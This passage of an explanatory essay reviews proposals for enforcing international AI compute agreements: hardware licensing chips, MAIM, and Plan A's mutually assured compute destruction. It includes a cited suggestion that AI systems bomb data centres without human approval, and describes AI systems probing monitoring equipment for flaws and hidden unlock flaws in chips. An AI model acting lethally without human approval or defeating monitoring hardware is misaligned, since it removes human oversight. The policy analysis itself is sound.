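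Chip lists updated every 90 days would be just good enough for the slowest breakout, even if the response took 40 days. Against a fleet of 500,000 chips, governments would need to have agreed on most of the response beforehand. Only an almost automatic response could work against the fastest breakout.

### Responses that leave the chips running

Governments may not want to end an agreement over a small violation. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), Onni Aarne and James Petrie suggest that in such a case the offender could temporarily accept more intrusive inspections to rebuild trust. But if inspectors found one secret data centre, other governments would wonder how many more there were.

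The next step up is for a country to resume its own programme. It needs nobody else's permission, and it could restart quickly if it had kept its chips and staff. This doesn't stop the breakout, but it reduces the advantage of having started first. However, both countries could then immediately redirect huge fleets of chips to everything the agreement had forbidden. The danger of such a race could also make the threat to restart hard to believe, as in one of Gan's cases.

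Cutting off the supply of new chips is less likely to start a race, but it has little effect on a short breakout. A forbidden run that would take 145 days on a country's existing chips would take about 123 days if its fleet grew at the world rate of 2.6-fold a year and every new chip could join the run. A complete cut-off on the first day would give other governments 22 more days, or about one more day if the run took 29 days on existing chips. A cut-off would also require cooperation from Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, which Friedman expects to bargain over their own interests. It would have much less effect on a country that makes its own chips.

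Sanctions usually take even longer to work, so they are more useful for deterring a breakout than for stopping one. They can also make detection harder, as they did when Iran responded to renewed sanctions by dropping its new inspection procedures.

### Chips that enforce the rules

A government could respond much faster if it could shut off the chips remotely. Aarne and Petrie study AI chips fitted with a "guarantee processor", a version of the secure processor that inspectors could use to check a chip's work. This processor could require a signed digital licence for the chip to keep working, or lock the chip if it can't confirm that an authorised server is nearby.

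If each licence lasted a day, a chip would stop working within a day of the signer refusing to renew its licence. Shorter licences would stop chips faster, but a fault in the licensing system would also interrupt ordinary services sooner. Aarne and Petrie suggest that, to prevent abuse, a signature from any one of several major states could be enough, so nobody could disable a chip unless all of them refused to sign. That would work against a smuggler but not against one of the major states, which could license its own chips.

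The guarantee processor could also enforce standing rules. For example, chips could block any training run above a certain number of FLOP unless the model had passed safety checks. They would accept new rules only if all the parties, or a large majority, had signed them. A government could leave the agreement by manufacturing ordinary chips again, but this would be slow enough for others to react. In the alternative design, chips only report what they do, and governments have to respond to violations themselves.

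Aarne and Petrie think chips that enforce the rules would be more stable than chips that only report on their use if a short breach could be decisive. If a country could gain an unbeatable lead by breaking the rules for a few hours, even an accurate report would come too late, whereas a chip that blocked the computation would make a response unnecessary. But if chips reported almost in real time, the decisive act would have to be extremely quick, and in April 2025 Aarne and Petrie did not find such a quick act particularly plausible.

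In most other circumstances, they expect reporting chips to be more stable than chips that lock, because locks can fail on one side only. A country that secretly found a flaw might unlock a very large number of its own chips while its rivals' chips remained locked. If new rules needed its signature, it could also block the update that would unlock its rivals' chips. With reporting chips, the rivals could resume their programmes as soon as they learned of the breach.

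A simple model shows why this matters. Give the agreement a value of 1 to each country and winning a race a value of V. Let c be the chance that a race ends in catastrophe, and q the chance that the first country to break out wins if there is no catastrophe. Losing is worth nothing. Breaking out does not pay if:

V × (1 − c) × q < 1

In Aarne and Petrie's example, V = 1.5 and c = 0.1, so the agreement is stable as long as q is below 0.74. If chips report quickly, both countries soon race on nearly equal terms, so q is close to 0.5 and breaking out is worth only 0.68. If a secret flaw in enforcing chips raised q to 0.8, breaking out would be worth 1.08, slightly more than keeping the agreement.

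The result depends heavily on V, the value a government places on winning. If V were 2, the limit on q would fall to 0.56. The paper also claims that breaking out is never worthwhile if c, the risk of catastrophe, is greater than 1 ÷ V, but its own inequality gives a threshold of 1 − 1 ÷ V. If V were 4, the risk would have to exceed 75 per cent to rule out a breakout, rather than 25 per cent.

Factory inspections would reduce the risk of hidden flaws. If testers examined one device in every 1,000, they would have about a 63 per cent chance of catching a batch of 1,000 compromised ones. Inspections would not help against a design flaw that every device shares. Aarne and Petrie suggest that two rival blocs could each supply a processor, and that a chip would lock if the two processors gave different results. They think the extra cost would be tolerable.

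The fastest estimate for Plan A in 2040 is 14 hours, which is close to the situation where Aarne and Petrie would prefer enforcement. An undiscovered flaw would also do the most damage then, because the country that found it would need only a day. As a compromise, they suggest that chips block a few clearly dangerous kinds of training and report on the rest.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Without such chips, or without any agreement, governments could still sabotage a rival's project. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang used the name Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) for deterrence based on this threat. The name refers to mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers do not attack each other because they expect a devastating reply. Under MAIM, a state that aggressively tried to dominate AI would expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt before it succeeded.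 Rivals might secretly degrade a training run or, at the extreme, bomb the data centre. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that sabotage is so easy that MAIM already describes the current situation.

*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) gives some support to this claim. It examines the security of US data centres and AI developers, including their buildings, energy supplies, hardware and staff, and concludes that the leading American laboratories are vulnerable to espionage and sabotage. However, this evidence covers only one country, and developers can improve their security.

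Covert sabotage also mostly just delays training, because the developer can return to the last uncorrupted snapshot of the model. If saboteurs corrupted a 145-day run on day 30 and the developer noticed on day 100, it would lose 70 days of training. If it noticed on day 31, it would lose one day and would probably fix the weakness the saboteurs had used.

The most common objection to MAIM is that nobody knows exactly what would trigger an attack. Rivals can count nuclear warheads, but a "bid for dominance" may look much like a company training its next product. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang point to AI systems that carry out AI research with little human involvement as the main danger, and want governments to make clear in advance how they would escalate. That would help, but research is automated gradually, so two governments could agree on the principle and still disagree about whether a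 particular laboratory had gone too far.

Critics also point out that a government can only sabotage a project it has found. The reply is that a frontier project is hard to hide from satellites and spies because it needs large data centres and many skilled people. This is fairly convincing for the largest projects today, but less so for dispersed projects, which will become more capable as training costs fall. The number of hidden chips in MIRI's upper guess would be enough for the 29-day run if their owner could use them together.

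The danger of escalation is probably the most serious objection. A country whose data centres are attacked may retaliate against other targets, and a country that expects an attack may rush to finish first. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recommend building data centres far from cities and using less violent sabotage where possible. This could reduce deaths, but a nuclear power would still take an attack on its territory seriously. The strikes on Iran are a poor precedent here because Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

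### Mutually assured compute destruction

Plan A is meant to make data centres easy to destroy without starting a war. Under mutually assured compute destruction (MACD), nearly all American data centres would be in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, and each country's chips would need encrypted "continue" messages from the other to keep running. If one country broke the deal, the other would stop the messages and destroy the data centres. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, describes how this could happen "bloodlessly" in those locations.

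According to one of the plan's authors, the sites would be close to the rival because the United States could not realistically defend a data centre in Mongolia from China, but could destroy the equipment as its staff left, so China could not take it. If the site were in America, China would have to attack American territory. The two countries might fight over it, or decide that destroying the chips was too much trouble and leave them running.

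Each country would keep a smaller reserve of chips, known as cold storage, outside the reach of this threat. The reserves would roughly preserve the balance of power from before the deal, which should make signing less frightening. They would also limit what destruction could achieve, since even 1 million H100e could repeat the largest known training run in about two weeks. Inspectors would still need to watch the reserves, but countries might well expel them if the deal were collapsing.

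Friedman objects that the plan treats Mongolia and Canada as convenient locations rather than sovereign states with their own interests. Their governments might demand a share of the computing power, or change their minds after an election. They would also be hosting targets that a nuclear power had a recognised reason to attack. Friedman adds that making infrastructure vulnerable does not necessarily create stability.

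### Detecting and destroying in time

Tom Davidson, writing for Forethought, doubts that MACD would work quickly enough. He argues that a delay of several days in detecting a breakout could be too long if an intelligence explosion took only days. The country breaking the deal might also copy its new models and algorithms to a safe place before it lost its data centres, which would give it a large advantage in the race to rebuild.

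Plan A's limit on outgoing data would make it slow to send out models but not algorithms. *Introducing Plan A* says that sending out a model's weights would take decades, which at one megabyte a second implies a file of more than 600 terabytes. At that rate, sending out 100 megabytes of code for a better training method would take less than two minutes. A government that had already defeated the monitoring equipment might also be able to remove the limit.

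Millions of AI systems with expert skills could search that equipment for weaknesses. Davidson suggests that AI systems everywhere should refuse such work, but admits this is tricky because people trying to strengthen the equipment have to look for the same weaknesses.

A government could detect the breakout and still fail to destroy the chips in time. Davidson imagines the United States secretly disabling the remote shut-off, then disrupting Chinese military operations and dropping troops into Mongolia to defend its data centres. He suggests keeping each country's forces away from its own data centres and out of the host country. A government could stop the chips in two separate ways, by destroying them or by withholding the "continue" messages. But Aarne and Petrie warn that neither country should trust a rival to design the processor that checks licences, because the rival could build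 in flaws that let it restrict the chips in unexpected ways.

A third AI power would make the arrangement harder. If Europe caught up, some of its data centres would have to be near the United States and some near China. The United States would depend on China to destroy those near China, and Davidson points out that China and Europe could break out together. The United States could not then stop them.

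### Choosing to destroy

Davidson worries most that a government would be able to carry out the threat but would choose not to. If the United States broke out and China destroyed the American data centres, China would expect to lose its own in return, whereas if it joined the race, both countries would keep theirs. The economic damage from destruction would be immediate and certain, while the danger from the breakout might still be in dispute.

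Destruction would also worsen China's position in any race that followed. Under Plan A, China would have more than half as much computing power as the United States by 2040, but the reserves would keep the division from before the deal, leaving China with a tenth as much as the United States. This also makes an American threat against China more believable, since the United States would increase its relative lead. Dividing the reserves differently could correct this, but the United States would have less reason to sign a deal that gave up its original lead.

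Plan A would put factories and robots in special zones that the rival could destroy along with the data centres, because by the 2030s they could quickly replace destroyed chips. Davidson concludes that carrying out the threat would mean destroying most of the physical economy. He notes that Nvidia successfully lobbied the US government to remove export controls on its chips, and expects the pressure against MACD to be far greater. If a country would lose half of everything it valued by carrying out the threat, its leaders would rationally do so only if they expected to lose more than that from an unanswered breakout. New leaders might not share the fears of those who signed the deal.

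His suggested remedy, as the stock of chips grows, is to have highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres without human approval when they detect a violation. This would make the threat more believable and save time, but a false alarm could destroy much of two economies. A system with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a false alarm each day would have about a 31 per cent chance of at least one in ten years.

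The comparison with nuclear deterrence mostly weakens the case for MACD. Under MAD, fear of retaliation discourages a country from using its weapons. Davidson points out that the same fear would discourage a country from destroying a cheat's data centres, which Plan A needs it to be willing to do. A defender of the plan could reply that breaking out is equivalent to launching the missiles. But a country facing a nuclear attack is about to lose most of what it would protect by holding back, whereas one that discovers an AI breakout still has its data centres, factories and robots, and can hope to keep them.

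Nuclear powers also have a much clearer signal. 1a3orn's *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* and the discussion below it note that radar stations can detect missiles and bombers, and that each government knows the others can see them. The sign of an AI breakout might be the opinion of a panel of experts who often disagree. That makes delay more likely, and it makes it easier for a government to claim a breakout that has not happened.

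A government might do this because MACD can serve other purposes. If China's economy depended less on AI chips than America's, China could gain by destroying both countries' data centres, so American leaders would hesitate to sign. Chinese leaders might worry that an unstable US president would trigger the destruction. 1a3orn argues that both governments would be exchanging a diffuse risk from AI for the definite risk of giving a rival the power to cripple their economy.

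*Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* calls Davidson's and 1a3orn's criticisms constructive. The author who explained the choice of Mongolia and Canada presents MACD less as a punishment than as a way for both countries to return to an agreed starting point if the deal ends. This argument is much more convincing for an open breakdown, in which neither country has yet gained a lead and both fear what the other will do with its chips, than for a secret breakout, in which the country that broke the deal can keep what it has learned after its data centres are gone.
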